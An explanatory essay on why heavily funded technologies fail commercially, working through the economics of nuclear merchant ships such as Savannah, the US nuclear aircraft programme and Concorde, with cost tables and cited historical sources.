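# Why Heavily Funded Technologies Fail Commercially: Nuclear Transport, Supersonic Airliners, Expert Systems and Fuel-Cell Cars, and What They Imply for Robots and AI

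## What does it mean for a heavily funded technology to fail commercially?

Governments and companies sometimes spend heavily on a new technology, get it to work, and then find that hardly anyone buys it. Nuclear-powered transport, supersonic airliners, expert systems and hydrogen fuel-cell cars are four well-known cases.

From the 1940s the United States, and later several other countries, tried to power ships and aircraft with nuclear reactors. Navies adopted reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, but only a handful of nuclear merchant ships sailed, and no aeroplane ever flew on nuclear power. Britain and France developed Concorde, which carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it. The expert systems of the 1980s were computer programs that applied if-then rules, which programmers had gathered from specialists such as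 doctors and engineers. They were the main commercial product of "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules written by people. Companies rushed to buy them but lost interest within a few years. A fuel-cell car makes electricity from hydrogen and emits only water. Several carmakers have put such cars on sale, but nearly all the drivers who gave up petrol have chosen battery cars.

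A technology fails commercially when it works but never wins a broad market without continuing subsidy. This definition leaves out technologies that were only proposed, and it counts a technology as a failure if it succeeds only while a government pays part of the price. Heavy funding does not prevent commercial failure, and it often arrives as an investment surge, a few years in which money for a technology grows far faster than its sales.

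Scholars have not agreed on a definition of failure. Baxter, Trott and Ellwood (2023), in *Reconceptualising innovation failure*, reviewed 69 publications and found eight descriptions, from a prototype that performs badly to a firm such as Kodak that misses a change in its industry. The historian Bauer (2006), in *Von Wasserwerfern und Mikrowellen*, asks whether the sellers ever earned back what they spent on development. By that test, a product can succeed in a tiny niche or fail despite being used everywhere. The test suits a company's accountants, but breadth of use matters more for forecasting whether a technology will change how most people travel or work.

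### Costs, competitors and niches

An invented example shows how a working product can fail. Suppose a shipyard spends $200 million designing a fast passenger ferry. This is a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the yard builds one boat or a thousand. Each boat then costs $10 million to build, which is the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The incumbent, the established technology that the newcomer must beat, is an ordinary ferry that sells for $12 million. Ferry operators think the extra speed is worth $2 million a boat, so they will pay up to $14 million. At that price, the yard makes $4 million on each boat and recovers its design cost with the fiftieth sale.

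Suppose the fast ferry cannot use ordinary docks, and new ones cost $3 million per boat. The docks are complementary infrastructure, which means something users need besides the product. Operators subtract this cost from what they will pay the yard, so they offer only $11 million for each boat. The yard's margin drops to $1 million per boat, and it must sell 200 boats instead of 50.

Then the makers of ordinary ferries fit better engines, and the fast boat's advantage shrinks to half a million dollars. Operators will now pay $9.5 million for a boat that costs $10 million to build. Selling more boats can't make the yard profitable unless higher volume also lowers the building cost. A grant of $1 million a boat would bring the customers back, but only for as long as the grant lasted.

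One customer may remain, an oil company that ferries crews to offshore rigs. It values speed far more than other buyers do and will pay $19 million each for eight boats. The yard earns $72 million above its building costs, which is enough to keep going but far too little to recover its $200 million. This is niche survival, lasting use in a small market that values the technology's special strength enough to pay for it. If the oil company wanted 25 boats, the yard would get all its money back and Bauer would count this as a success, even though everyone else would still ride ordinary ferries.

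Bauer's cases include real examples of these troubles. In 1989 an American firm presented a Stirling engine for cars, which burns its fuel outside the cylinders and so runs quietly and cleanly. It used about a third less fuel than ordinary petrol engines. But diesel engines had improved, and catalytic converters let petrol engines meet the pollution limits, so carmakers had no reason to switch. Stirling engines were used in submarines. In Germany the engineer Eberhard Westphal devised a river freight system of floating tubes that special cranes would lift out of the water. Trials began in 1940 without the cranes. After the war nobody would pay to install them in the ports, and the system disappeared.

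### Technical failure, investor loss and delay

A technology fails technically when it does not do what its makers said it would. This kind of failure is the easiest to confuse with commercial failure and, in principle, the easiest to tell apart from it, but in practice the line can blur. In November 1977 the company that ran most of the mines in Germany's Ruhr opened a pit in Dortmund where water cannon cut the coal and pumps carried it to the surface through pipes. Two large trials had apparently shown that the method was ready. Bauer went back to the records and found that one trial was done in easy geology. In the other, the plant that processed the coal was too small for a full test, so engineers had estimated the output from short runs. The coal in Dortmund was tough and rubbery, and the cannon could not cut it at a reasonable cost.

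The company then renamed the pit a research project, which allowed the federal research ministry to cover half of its operating losses. The pit closed in 1980, after an explosion killed eight miners. Supporters continued to argue that the method would have succeeded at a better site. Water can cut coal, but whether hydraulic mining "worked" depends on the price and conditions under which people expect it to work, and a subsidy can delay a clear answer for years.

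Investor loss is a different kind of failure, in which the technology spreads but the people who paid for it lose their money. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is the classic case. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that investors put about £44 million into railway construction in 1847, some 7 per cent of the country's GDP. Their plans implied that railway revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. An index of railway shares fell 64 per cent, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. In 1855 the *Economist* judged that commercially the railways were "great failures".

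Yet the network grew from 2,441 miles to 8,280 in the ten years to 1855, and reached about 24,000 at its peak in the early 1920s. Between 1845 and 1852 the capital invested in railways trebled while revenue grew about two and a half times, so passenger and freight traffic was growing, but not fast enough to reward the extra capital. The *Economist*'s phrase was right about the shareholders but badly wrong about the technology.

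The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s followed the same course, but faster. Telecom executives repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, or growing roughly sixteenfold a year. An industry official told Gerena, in *Beyond the Turmoil*, that it was actually about doubling each year. Odlyzko reports in slides on the crash that long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. In June 2001 only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was active, according to the Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

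Prices then fell sharply because nearly all of a network's cost is fixed. Serving one more customer adds little expense, so owners with empty cables will accept almost any price. Gerena reports that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. Several network owners went bankrupt, while companies that needed capacity got it at about a tenth of the old price. According to *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, in the trade journal ISE Magazine, the world's networks eventually used all the idle fibre. Even if some strands stayed dark, fibre optics clearly had a market.

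Investors can lose money on a technology that benefits its users when competitors copy a good idea and pass the gains on in lower prices. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Bubbles do not always serve the public well, however. The historian William Quinn told Harford that the railway mania left Britain with a badly planned rail network whose faults persist today. Investors do not always lose either, and those who held on after the smaller railway mania of the 1830s eventually did well.

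Delay is the hardest of the three to tell from commercial failure, because the two look identical at the time. Raytheon, an American defence company, put the first microwave oven on sale in 1947. It was the size of a refrigerator, cost $2,000 and sold to a few large kitchens, and Raytheon stopped making it after some years. An observer in 1955 would have called it a commercial failure, and all the evidence then available would have supported that judgment. From the 1960s Japanese firms made the oven smaller and cheaper. By the 1980s many more people lived alone and more women had jobs, and households wanted quick meals. Bauer concludes that one can diagnose failure only for a particular period and place.

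This is a problem for any definition that uses the word "never". The best available check is to ask what kept the technology from selling and whether that could change. The size and price of an oven could change, but some obstacles are physical, and those are much harder to overcome with money.

### What "investment" meant in the four cases

The four technologies drew their money from different sources, and their funders wanted different things. The American government built the nuclear ship *Savannah* to showcase peaceful uses of nuclear power and paid for reactor-driven aircraft as military research. Both projects relied on public appropriations, and nobody expected a nuclear bomber to make a profit. The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde, but airlines were then supposed to buy it on its merits.

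Money for expert systems came from venture capital, government research grants and the budgets of large companies. A company that bought the software and hired a team to write rules was both an investor and a customer, so some of the apparent investment was also the industry's revenue. For fuel-cell cars, investment covers the carmakers' own research, the losses they accept on each car, and public money for filling stations and buyers' rebates. The rebates are also the continuing subsidy that the definition of commercial failure rules out.

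Giving a dollar total for each case would therefore be misleading. Venture capitalists invest because they expect sales, so their spending is at least some evidence of demand, whereas an air force's spending is almost no evidence of it. Bauer concedes that a commercial test is less useful where the state has replaced the market. This applies fully to the nuclear aircraft, which also never worked. It is only loosely comparable to the other cases, because merchant ships, airliners, office software and cars all needed buyers who were free to refuse them.

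### Failure for whom, and when

Historians of technology also distrust the word "failure" because it depends on who is judging. *Re-writing the "book of blots"* (Gooday, 1998) argues that failure is a judgment people make by the standards of their own time and society, not a property of the machine, and that people with other standards may disagree. Drawing on Gooday and on Hans-Joachim Braun's 1992 introduction to a symposium on failed innovations, Bauer similarly argues that different groups judge by different criteria and that agreement, if any, exists only within a group.

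A technology can also fail in one place and succeed in another. In *Theorizing failure in digital media*, Magaudda and Balbi (2024) give the example of WAP, a 1997 standard for reading internet pages on mobile phones. Western users found it slow, expensive and clumsy, and gave it up. Japanese operators adopted a version closer to the ordinary web, which helped make the mobile internet popular there years before the smartphone.

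Whether a technology counts as a failure can depend on when it is judged, as the Picturephone shows. The Bell telephone company showed this video telephone in 1964 and lost nearly half a billion dollars on it, according to Crotty (2014), in *Stories of Tech Failure*. The equipment worked, but *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) finds that customers liked the idea and did not want to use it themselves. Mobile operators promoted video calls again in the early 2000s, with little success, but such calls are now routine. Magaudda and Balbi draw on Lipartito (2003), in *Picturephone and the Information Age*, to suggest that people forget failures, and that this can help because someone then tries the idea again. They list artificial intelligence among the technologies that have been born more than once, which is a reason to say that expert systems failed but not that AI did.

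The word "failure" is still useful despite these cautions. Bell's shareholders did lose money on the Picturephone of the 1970s, and refusing to call it a failure does not explain why. But a claim of failure should state the use and period it covers. Nuclear propulsion failed in merchant shipping but succeeded in submarines. By 2003, supersonic passenger flight had failed as a way for airlines to make money with the aircraft of that period. The verdict on fuel-cell cars is the most provisional of the four, because carmakers are still trying.

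### The selection problem

People remember these four technologies together because they failed, so no one can tell from their histories how often heavily funded technologies fail. The histories would be the same whether these were the only failures among eight such technologies, a failure rate of one half, or among four hundred, a rate of one in a hundred.

A feature that failed technologies share proves little about why they failed until someone has checked how often successful ones share it. Governments put money into all four technologies, for example, but they also paid for much of the early work on jet engines and the internet, so the four cases don't show that government money leads to failure.

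Studying only successes is no better. Bauer (2013), in *Failed innovations*, points out that it makes technical change look straight and rational, and that companies encourage this illusion by closing their archives to people who want to study failures. The famous failures are therefore also a biased sample of failures, tilted towards projects too large or too public to hide. They can still show, step by step and with figures, how a working technology loses its market. Estimating how often that happens requires a list of technologies that someone drew up before knowing their outcomes.

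## Why did nuclear power not spread to merchant ships and aircraft?

A nuclear ship is a steamship that gets its heat from a reactor. In the most common design, the reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, which stays liquid because it is under high pressure. This hot water flows through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives turbines geared to the propeller. An oil-fired steamship of the 1950s worked the same way from the turbines onwards.

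Nuclear power was attractive for ships because it let them sail far and fast without refuelling. The first nuclear merchant ship, the American *Savannah*, could sail some 300,000 nautical miles on one load of uranium, about fourteen times round the world. It needed no large oil tanks and could sustain a high speed for as long as its crew liked. Speed is expensive for an oil-burning ship because the power a hull needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going a quarter faster takes about twice the power. With a reactor, the extra power uses only a little more uranium.

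A reactor replaces a shipowner's fuel bill, which depends on how much the ship sails, with a fixed cost that continues even when the ship is idle. Whether this saves money depends on the price of the reactor and everything needed to support it, and on how heavily the ship is used.

### Four cargo ships

President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear merchant ship *Savannah* in 1955, and his administration told Congress that the only return it sought was goodwill. The ship cost $46.9 million, including $28.3 million for the reactor and its fuel. The designers gave it thirty staterooms, a swimming pool and a hull tapered like a yacht's, which made the forward holds slow to load. It could carry only about 8,500 tons of freight.

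From 1962 to 1965 the nuclear merchant ship *Savannah* sailed 90,000 miles as a demonstration and called at 55 ports. The Maritime Administration, the government agency that owned it, then chartered it to a subsidiary of the shipping line American Export Isbrandtsen for a dollar a year to test it as an ordinary freighter. The line kept the staterooms closed because passengers would have cost more than they paid. The ship performed well technically, making 19 voyages in three years, and did not need refueling until 1968, after about six years of operation. Officials had been optimistic, and Robb (1963) concluded in *The Maritime Nuclear Propulsion Program* that nuclear ships could compete on cost. But the government laid *Savannah* up at the end of 1971 and never built another nuclear merchant ship.

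Other countries built three more nuclear merchant ships. West Germany launched the ore carrier *Otto Hahn* in 1964 and ran it until 1979, but had to negotiate its entry to ports country by country, according to Breakbulk News' *Three Nuclear Ship Designs Win Approval in 60 Days* (2026). Its owners later replaced the reactor with diesel engines. Japan's *Mutsu* leaked radiation through its shielding in 1974, during its first reactor test at sea. Local fishermen blockaded the ship, and it never entered commercial service. The Soviet barge carrier *Sevmorput* entered service in 1988 and is the only one of the four still operating. It belongs to the state company that runs Russia's nuclear icebreakers, so it can use their yard and trained crews.

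### What *Savannah* cost to run

The best evidence on the economics is *Costs of Operating the Nuclear Merchant Ship Savannah*, a 1970 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress. In its first three years of freight service, the ship earned about $2.6 million a year, while voyage expenses, port charges and cargo handling cost about $3.3 million. With the operator's fee, its overheads and the special nuclear services included, the government paid about $2.9 million a year. The government also subsidised ordinary American ships on the same route, because American crews cost more than foreign ones, but *Savannah* cost it about $2 million a year more than they did.

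Nearly all of that difference, about $1.9 million, paid for three things that an ordinary ship does without. Crew training cost $300,000 a year. A shore staff of about ten people, who surveyed ports and arranged the ship's entry to them, cost $409,000 with their expenses. The largest item was a servicing yard in Galveston, Texas, which cost $1,162,000. The yard had a special barge, a water-filled pit for spent fuel and 25 acres of empty land for public safety. It served only one ship, which once stayed away for two years.

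The yard's manager and government officials told GAO that the yard could easily service ten ships, each refuelling every two and a half years. Ten ships would need four refuellings a year, and the first refuelling lasted from August to October, so the officials and the manager may have overstated how easy this would be. Still, the yard clearly had room for more ships.

If ten ships had shared all three costs and the totals had not grown, each ship would have paid $187,000 a year instead of $1,871,000. But ten ships need ten trained crews, so the training total would have grown. If each ship had still paid $300,000 for training and shared only the yard and the shore staff, it would have paid $457,000 a year. The extra cost of running a nuclear ship would have fallen from $2 million a year to between $0.3 million and $0.6 million. On these figures alone, *Savannah*'s trouble was mostly that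 it had no sister ships.

But GAO left the price of the ship and its nuclear fuel out of the totals. An ordinary shipowner paid for the vessel and its oil out of freight revenue. *Savannah* lost money even though its operator paid only a dollar a year for the ship and nothing for the uranium.

Including the reactor's cost requires some assumptions. If oil-fired boilers for a ship of this size would have cost $4 million, the reactor and its first fuel cost $24.3 million more. An owner who borrowed that sum at 5 per cent and repaid it in equal annual instalments over 20 years would have paid $1.95 million a year. The $4 million is a guess, but doubling it lowers the yearly payment by only about a sixth.

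| Extra yearly cost of a nuclear ship, in millions of dollars | *Savannah* alone | One of ten ships, sharing everything | One of ten ships, each training its own crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew training | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Shore staff | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Servicing yard | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Other running costs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Reactor, net of an ordinary plant | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
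| Total | 3.95 | 2.27 | 2.54 |

If ten nuclear ships had shared a yard and shore staff, each would have avoided most of that cost, but each would still have needed its own reactor. Building ten reactors to the same design would probably have made each one cheaper, since engineers do the design work once and yards get better with practice. But even if a reactor had cost no more than a boiler, each ship would still have cost $0.3 million to $0.6 million a year more to run than its oil-fired rivals at 1960s oil prices.

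### Would dearer oil have saved it?

Fuel oil rose from about $20 a ton when *Savannah* stopped work to about $80 in 1974. Admirers of the ship have argued that at the 1974 price it would have cost no more to operate than an ordinary freighter. Their argument has some merit, but it applies better to a different ship.

*Savannah* spent too little time at sea for a $60-a-ton rise in the price of oil to make it competitive. In freight service it sailed about 80,000 miles a year, which takes some 3,800 hours, or 160 days, at 21 knots. It spent the rest of the year in port or under maintenance. A 20,000-horsepower steam plant burned roughly half a pound of oil per horsepower each hour, or about 17,000 tons over the year. The price rise would have added about $1 million a year to an oil-fired rival's costs. That is half of the $2 million by which *Savannah*'s running costs exceeded the usual subsidy,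 not counting the cost of the reactor. To close the whole gap, the ship would have had to steam for roughly 300 days a year.

Ten nuclear ships sharing a yard would have been cheaper to run than oil-fired ones at 1974 prices, but not by enough to pay for their reactors. If they had also steamed for 300 days a year, they would have nearly broken even. A big container ship or tanker can steam that many days, but a 1960s freighter that loaded its cargo piece by piece could not. The oil shock therefore strengthened the case for nuclear power in large, fast ships that nobody had yet built with reactors.

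Shipowners could also use less oil without buying reactors. They slowed their ships down, and dropping from 21 knots to 16 cuts the fuel burned per mile by about 40 per cent. They also switched from steam turbines to diesel engines, which used much less oil for the same power. Both changes were quicker and less risky than ordering a reactor. A reactor ordered in 1974 would have entered service by about 1980, only six years before oil prices collapsed in 1986.

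### Crews, ports and liability

Nuclear ships also had problems that are harder to price. *Savannah*'s nuclear engineers and deck officers quarrelled over who should earn more, and in 1963 the engineers shut down the reactor at Galveston and went on strike. The government cancelled its contract with the first operator, States Marine Lines, and training a new crew for the next operator took almost a year. The head of the Maritime Administration later told GAO that no other company had shown substantial interest in running the ship.

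Staff were expensive to train and had nowhere else to work. A reactor operator needed four to five months in the classroom and another four to five months aboard. By June 1969 the programme had trained 88 licensed operators, all for one ship.

Nuclear merchant ships needed, and still need, permission from foreign governments to enter their ports. International safety rules require the country where a nuclear ship is registered to reach an agreement with each country it visits. An ordinary freighter can change destination mid-voyage to pick up a better cargo, but a nuclear one can do so only if the new port's government has agreed. Under British regulations of 2022, a safety assessment is due twelve months before the ship arrives, Breakbulk News reports. The obstacle shrinks as more ships sail, because an agreement can cover later visits, so the first owners face most of the difficulty.

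Insurance was easy to get for everything except the reactor. Private insurers covered *Savannah* for injuries and damaged cargo at normal rates but excluded nuclear accidents, for which American law provided up to $500 million of government cover. For the ordinary cover, insurers charged about $369,000 between 1965 and early 1970, and by November 1969 they had paid out less than $38,000. Governments tried to settle liability for nuclear accidents internationally with a convention in 1962, but it never came into force. A private owner today would still have to negotiate cover ship by ship.

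The owner of an old oil-fired freighter can sell it for scrap, but disposing of *Savannah*'s reactor took decades. The government removed the fuel in 1975, and the reactor stayed aboard until November 2022, fifty years after it had stopped working. Throughout that time the ship needed a berth, a licence and someone to look after it.

### The nuclear aircraft programme

In May 1946 the US Air Force hired the Fairchild company to find out whether a reactor could propel a bomber. A bomber that did not run out of fuel could reach any target and stay aloft far longer than conventional bombers. A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and uses the hot air to turn a turbine and push the aircraft forward. In a nuclear jet engine, heat from a reactor would replace the burning fuel.

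General Electric and Pratt & Whitney tried different ways of moving heat from the reactor to the engine. General Electric chose the direct cycle, in which air from the compressor passes through the reactor and then out through the turbine. This is simple and fairly light, but the air can carry out radioactive material if the fuel's casing fails. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal picks up heat in the reactor and passes it to a second loop of liquid metal, which feeds radiators inside the engine. This keeps the air out of the reactor but adds pumps, pipes and weight.

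General Electric got further, running a turbojet on nuclear heat for the first time on 31 January 1956 (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962, *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*). A later reactor powered two engines for 64 hours without a break, according to *History in Two* by the Air Force historian Waid. Both tests took place on the ground. A converted B-36 bomber flew with a working reactor aboard, but conventional engines propelled it.

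Shielding was the hardest physical problem. Dense material such as lead stops gamma rays, and material rich in hydrogen slows neutrons, so a shield needs both. Its thickness depends mainly on the radiation, and even a small reactor needs a thick shield. A shell of lead 15 centimetres thick around a sphere two metres across weighs about 25 tonnes, without the hydrogen-rich layer. *Savannah* could carry lead, plastic and four feet of concrete because water supports a ship's weight, but an aircraft's wings have to lift every tonne of shielding.

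Designers of nuclear aircraft saved weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. This let radiation into the rest of the aircraft, where it could damage tyres, oil, insulation and electronics, so engineers had to test or redesign all of these. The divided shield also did little to protect ground crews, who would have had to service an aircraft that stayed radioactive after landing.

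The American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft had cost $1,040 million when the government ended it in March 1961, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear research, paid almost equal shares. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

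GAO blamed part of the waste on indecision. From April 1952 until it ended, the nuclear aircraft programme had eight successive aims, one of which lasted only about two months. The government first wanted a demonstration flight, then research, then a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and burn ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash. Later it wanted an aircraft that would stay on patrol and launch missiles. Some facilities were finished after the programme no longer needed them. By October 1962, an $8 million test building in Idaho, with a hangar, had been used only for storage. In Georgia, contractors had spent $400,000 on a road and two bridges to a laboratory that the programme cancelled.

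Steadier management might have produced a flying aircraft, but the Air Force probably would not have wanted it. In May 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers judged that the direct cycle was ready to fly an experimental aircraft. Two months later Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, replied in effect that this was the wrong goal. He wrote that after some $900 million the programme was still at least four years from flying an engine that "can just barely fly", because most of the money had gone on short cuts to an early flight and little on a better reactor.

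Range was the nuclear bomber's one great advantage, but it mattered less each year as the alternatives improved. The Air Force had begun work on ballistic missiles at about the same time as the nuclear bomber, and by 1961 missiles could reach another continent in half an hour with no crew to shield. Ordinary bombers could also fly further than before and refuel in the air. President Kennedy ordered a review of military projects when he took office, and the nuclear aircraft programme ended about two months later.

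### Where reactors stayed

Reactors did survive in a niche at sea, most clearly in submarines. A diesel submarine has to surface or raise an air pipe to run its engines and recharge its batteries. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, which a diesel boat can't do however cheap oil is. Navies can also share support across a fleet, which isn't possible with a lone ship. By the late 1960s, the US Navy had dozens of nuclear submarines that shared schools, yards and spare parts.

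The advantage is smaller for surface warships. An aircraft carrier with a reactor can steam fast for long periods and carry aircraft fuel in the space its own fuel would have taken. The United States and France think this is worth the money, but Britain built its newest carriers without reactors. The US Navy also tried nuclear cruisers. Although it didn't need to make a profit, it had retired all of them by the end of the 1990s, largely because they cost too much to run.

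Icebreakers are the one civilian niche for nuclear propulsion. Breaking thick ice takes very high power for weeks at a time, far from any fuel depot, and an oil-fired icebreaker may have to leave its convoy to refuel. The Soviet Union launched the nuclear icebreaker *Lenin* in 1957, and the Russian state still pays for a nuclear fleet to keep its Arctic sea route open. These ships work mostly in Russian waters, so they rarely need access to foreign ports.

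### The revival of nuclear shipping

Shipowners under pressure to cut carbon emissions have become interested in reactors again. Morgan (2026) reports in *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews* that three designs received an approval in principle between June and July 2026. They are a large South Korean container ship with two reactors, a car carrier, and a reactor from a consortium led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An approval in principle comes from a classification society, a body that checks ships against technical standards. It means only that an early concept looks feasible, and it doesn't permit anyone to build or operate the design. None had a construction contract or a country ready to license it.

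In November 2026, the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries and the American reactor company Tesser Atomics agreed to develop a nuclear-powered liquefied natural gas carrier for the Atlantic trade. The agreement is a development partnership, not a firm order (Schuler, 2026, *South Korean Shipbuilder Advances Plans for Nuclear-Powered LNG Carrier*). No construction contract for any of these ships was publicly known by the end of that month.

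Regulators and companies are now working on some of the old obstacles. The international safety code for nuclear merchant ships dates from 1981 and was written for reactors cooled by pressurised water, while several of the new designs use molten salt. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, aims to adopt a new code in 2030. The British company Core Power wants to start building ships from 2028 and plans a dedicated American yard to install, refuel and service their reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Core Power teams up with US Administration on maritime nuclear* (2026). Unlike the similar yard in Galveston, this one is planned for a fleet from the start, and it makes sense only if that fleet is built.

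The price of the reactor is still the larger problem. Schuler cites an October 2026 study which found that a nuclear gas carrier could cost about 2.5 times as much to build as an ordinary one, though cheaper fuel might offset some of this over time. If the ordinary ship costs $250 million, the nuclear one costs $375 million more, or about $30 million a year on the loan terms used above for *Savannah*. If the ordinary ship burns 80 tons of fuel a day for 300 days a year, its fuel would have to cost about $1,250 a ton for the nuclear ship to break even, even with free uranium and no extra staff. That is roughly twice the usual price in recent years. A heavy charge on carbon emissions could make up much of the difference, as could a reactor that shipyards learned to build for half the price.

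## Why did supersonic airliners not replace slower ones?

In the 1950s most people in aviation expected airliners to keep getting faster. Jets were taking over from propellers, and air forces already had supersonic fighters. Soon Britain and France, the United States and the Soviet Union were designing supersonic airliners. Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 eventually carried passengers, but no supersonic airliner has flown since 2003, and today's jets cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958.

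Concorde is a clearer case of commercial failure than the nuclear aircraft because it worked. For 27 years it crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time, but the only airlines that bought it belonged to the two governments that had paid to develop it.

### What speed does to an aircraft

A moving aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at cruising height. Above that speed, known as Mach 1, the aircraft overtakes its own waves, which pile up into shock waves. Making shock waves takes energy, so a supersonic aircraft has a kind of drag that slower ones hardly have.

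Engineers compare designs by their lift-to-drag ratio, which is the weight an aircraft can hold up for each unit of drag. A Boeing 747 manages about 17 at its cruising speed, while Concorde managed about 7 at Mach 2, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne. *Concorde* (2002), edited by Owen, records a 1998 meeting of officials, engineers and airline managers who had worked on the aircraft. It gives Concorde's full weight as 400,000 pounds, of which half was fuel and only 25,000 pounds, or 6 per cent, was payload (passengers and their bags). Payload is about 20 per cent of a 747's weight.

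Concorde used five to seven times as much fuel as a subsonic jet to carry a tonne of payload the same distance. Its engines were more efficient at Mach 2 than a 747's are at cruising speed, but this only partly made up for its higher drag, so it burned nearly twice as much fuel per mile as a 747 for each tonne of aircraft weight. It also carried less than a third as much payload for each tonne of aircraft weight. Multiplying these two differences gives about six times as much fuel per tonne of payload. Per seat, Concorde used only three to four times as much fuel, because much of a 747's payload is freight.

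Concorde carried so little payload that small errors mattered a great deal. If its range had been 2 per cent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* blames a shortage of engine thrust, and points out that flights from Washington, which is slightly further from Europe than New York, had to carry fewer passengers.

Nick Gardner, who estimated costs in the British government's Concorde office, told the 1998 meeting how one problem led to the next. The aircraft had grown heavier, so it needed larger wheels. These did not fit inside the wing, so the designers added a bulge. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry it, and then even larger wheels. Gardner said that engineers had to redesign the whole aircraft at least twice, using more expensive materials each time, and that it cost about four times as much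 to build as they had expected.

An airliner also has to take off and land, and the best shape for that works poorly at Mach 2. Long, fairly straight wings lift well at low speed, while thin, swept-back wings make weaker shock waves. Concorde had a slender delta, a narrow triangular wing with sharp edges. At low speed the pilots flew with the nose high, so that air rolled up into vortices above the wing and gave extra lift. This also caused a lot of drag, so the plane needed more engine power near airports.

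The engines involved a similar compromise. The best engine for a subsonic jet has a large fan that pushes a lot of air backwards fairly slowly, which is quiet and saves fuel. At Mach 2 a wide fan causes too much drag, so Concorde used turbojets, which push less air much faster and make far more noise. Engineers spent over 400 hours of test flying on the air intakes alone, whose moving ramps had to slow the incoming air by about 1,000 miles an hour within 14 feet. The flight-test programme took about 5,500 hours, compared with less than 1,500 for the 747.

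The sonic boom was the one problem that engineers at the time could not solve. An aircraft's shock waves spread out in a cone that sweeps across the ground for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic, so everyone along the route hears a bang, not only the people below the point where it passes Mach 1. When the American government tested booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27 per cent of residents said they could not accept them regularly. Britain later asked India to let Concorde fly supersonically over its southern tip, where about 25 million people would have heard it. According to the former trade secretary Edmund Dell, India replied that it would consider the request if Britain allowed the same flights over its own territory.

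### A treaty without an exit

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a treaty signed on 29 November 1962. They would share the work, costs and proceeds equally, and neither had a right to withdraw. People at the 1998 meeting remembered different reasons why the treaty gave no right to withdraw. A former private secretary recalled the minister Peter Thorneycroft saying that nobody could start something so large with the French while assuming they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard that the British wanted to keep the French from backing out.

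Britain tried to leave the project in 1964. Its new government announced in October that it wanted to re-examine the project, but government lawyers warned that France could win about £200 million in damages, and by January 1965 the government had given up. The treaty was not the only reason the project continued. By 1974 the lawyers thought Britain could probably get out of the treaty, because oil prices had risen and most of the expected orders had vanished. But the British prime minister and the French president took only about fifteen minutes to agree to finish 16 aircraft, according to the official then in charge of the project in London.

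In 1962, Concorde's development was first estimated to cost £150 million to £170 million. By the end of 1973 the estimate was £1,065 million, according to Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament. That was more than six times the original, but prices had also risen steeply. In constant 1962 prices the estimate was £575 million, about three and a half times the original. The fivefold overrun that some writers cite falls between these two multiples. The total was still rising when passenger service began, and Hansard (1976) gives it as £1,154 million.

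The manufacturers had planned for about 150 Concordes and equipped their factories to build three a month, but they built only 20. Six were prototypes or development aircraft, and 14 went to airlines. Sixteen airlines had reserved 74 places in the production queue by 1967, but these were not firm orders, and the head of the British Aircraft Corporation, the British manufacturer, called them "phoney". Pan American, the most important foreign customer, gave up its places in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed. British Airways bought five Concordes and Air France bought four. Their governments gave them the other five for almost nothing.

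Even with a full order book, Concorde's manufacturers would at first have lost money on each aircraft, before counting development costs. Jock Lowe, a Concorde captain and manager at British Airways, said that an airline would have paid at most £35 million for one, and that each cost at least twice that to build.

### How British Airways made it pay

British Airways and Air France both lost money on Concorde in nearly every one of its first five years. British Airways had expected to fly each aircraft for 7.5 hours a day but averaged 2.6. Its only profitable route was London to New York, which did not begin until November 1977, a month after the airlines won a long court case over noise.

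In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off the £160 million it had spent on Concorde, in return for 80 per cent of any future surplus. In 1984 the airline bought the stock of spare parts for £16.5 million, took over the support costs the government had been paying and kept all later profits. By then it had cut Concorde's unprofitable routes and added charter flights. It had also asked passengers to guess the fare. Most guessed too high, so it raised the fare to match their guesses.

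After that, Concorde made an operating profit for British Airways. Others at the meeting said the airline had flown free aircraft. Lowe objected that it had taken on support costs of more than £10 million in the first year, about as much as the interest on the purchase price would have been. This is a fair point, but that price was well below the cost of building the aircraft, and neither airline ever contributed to the development cost. Concorde survived only on one lucrative route, after taxpayers had paid most of the fixed cost.

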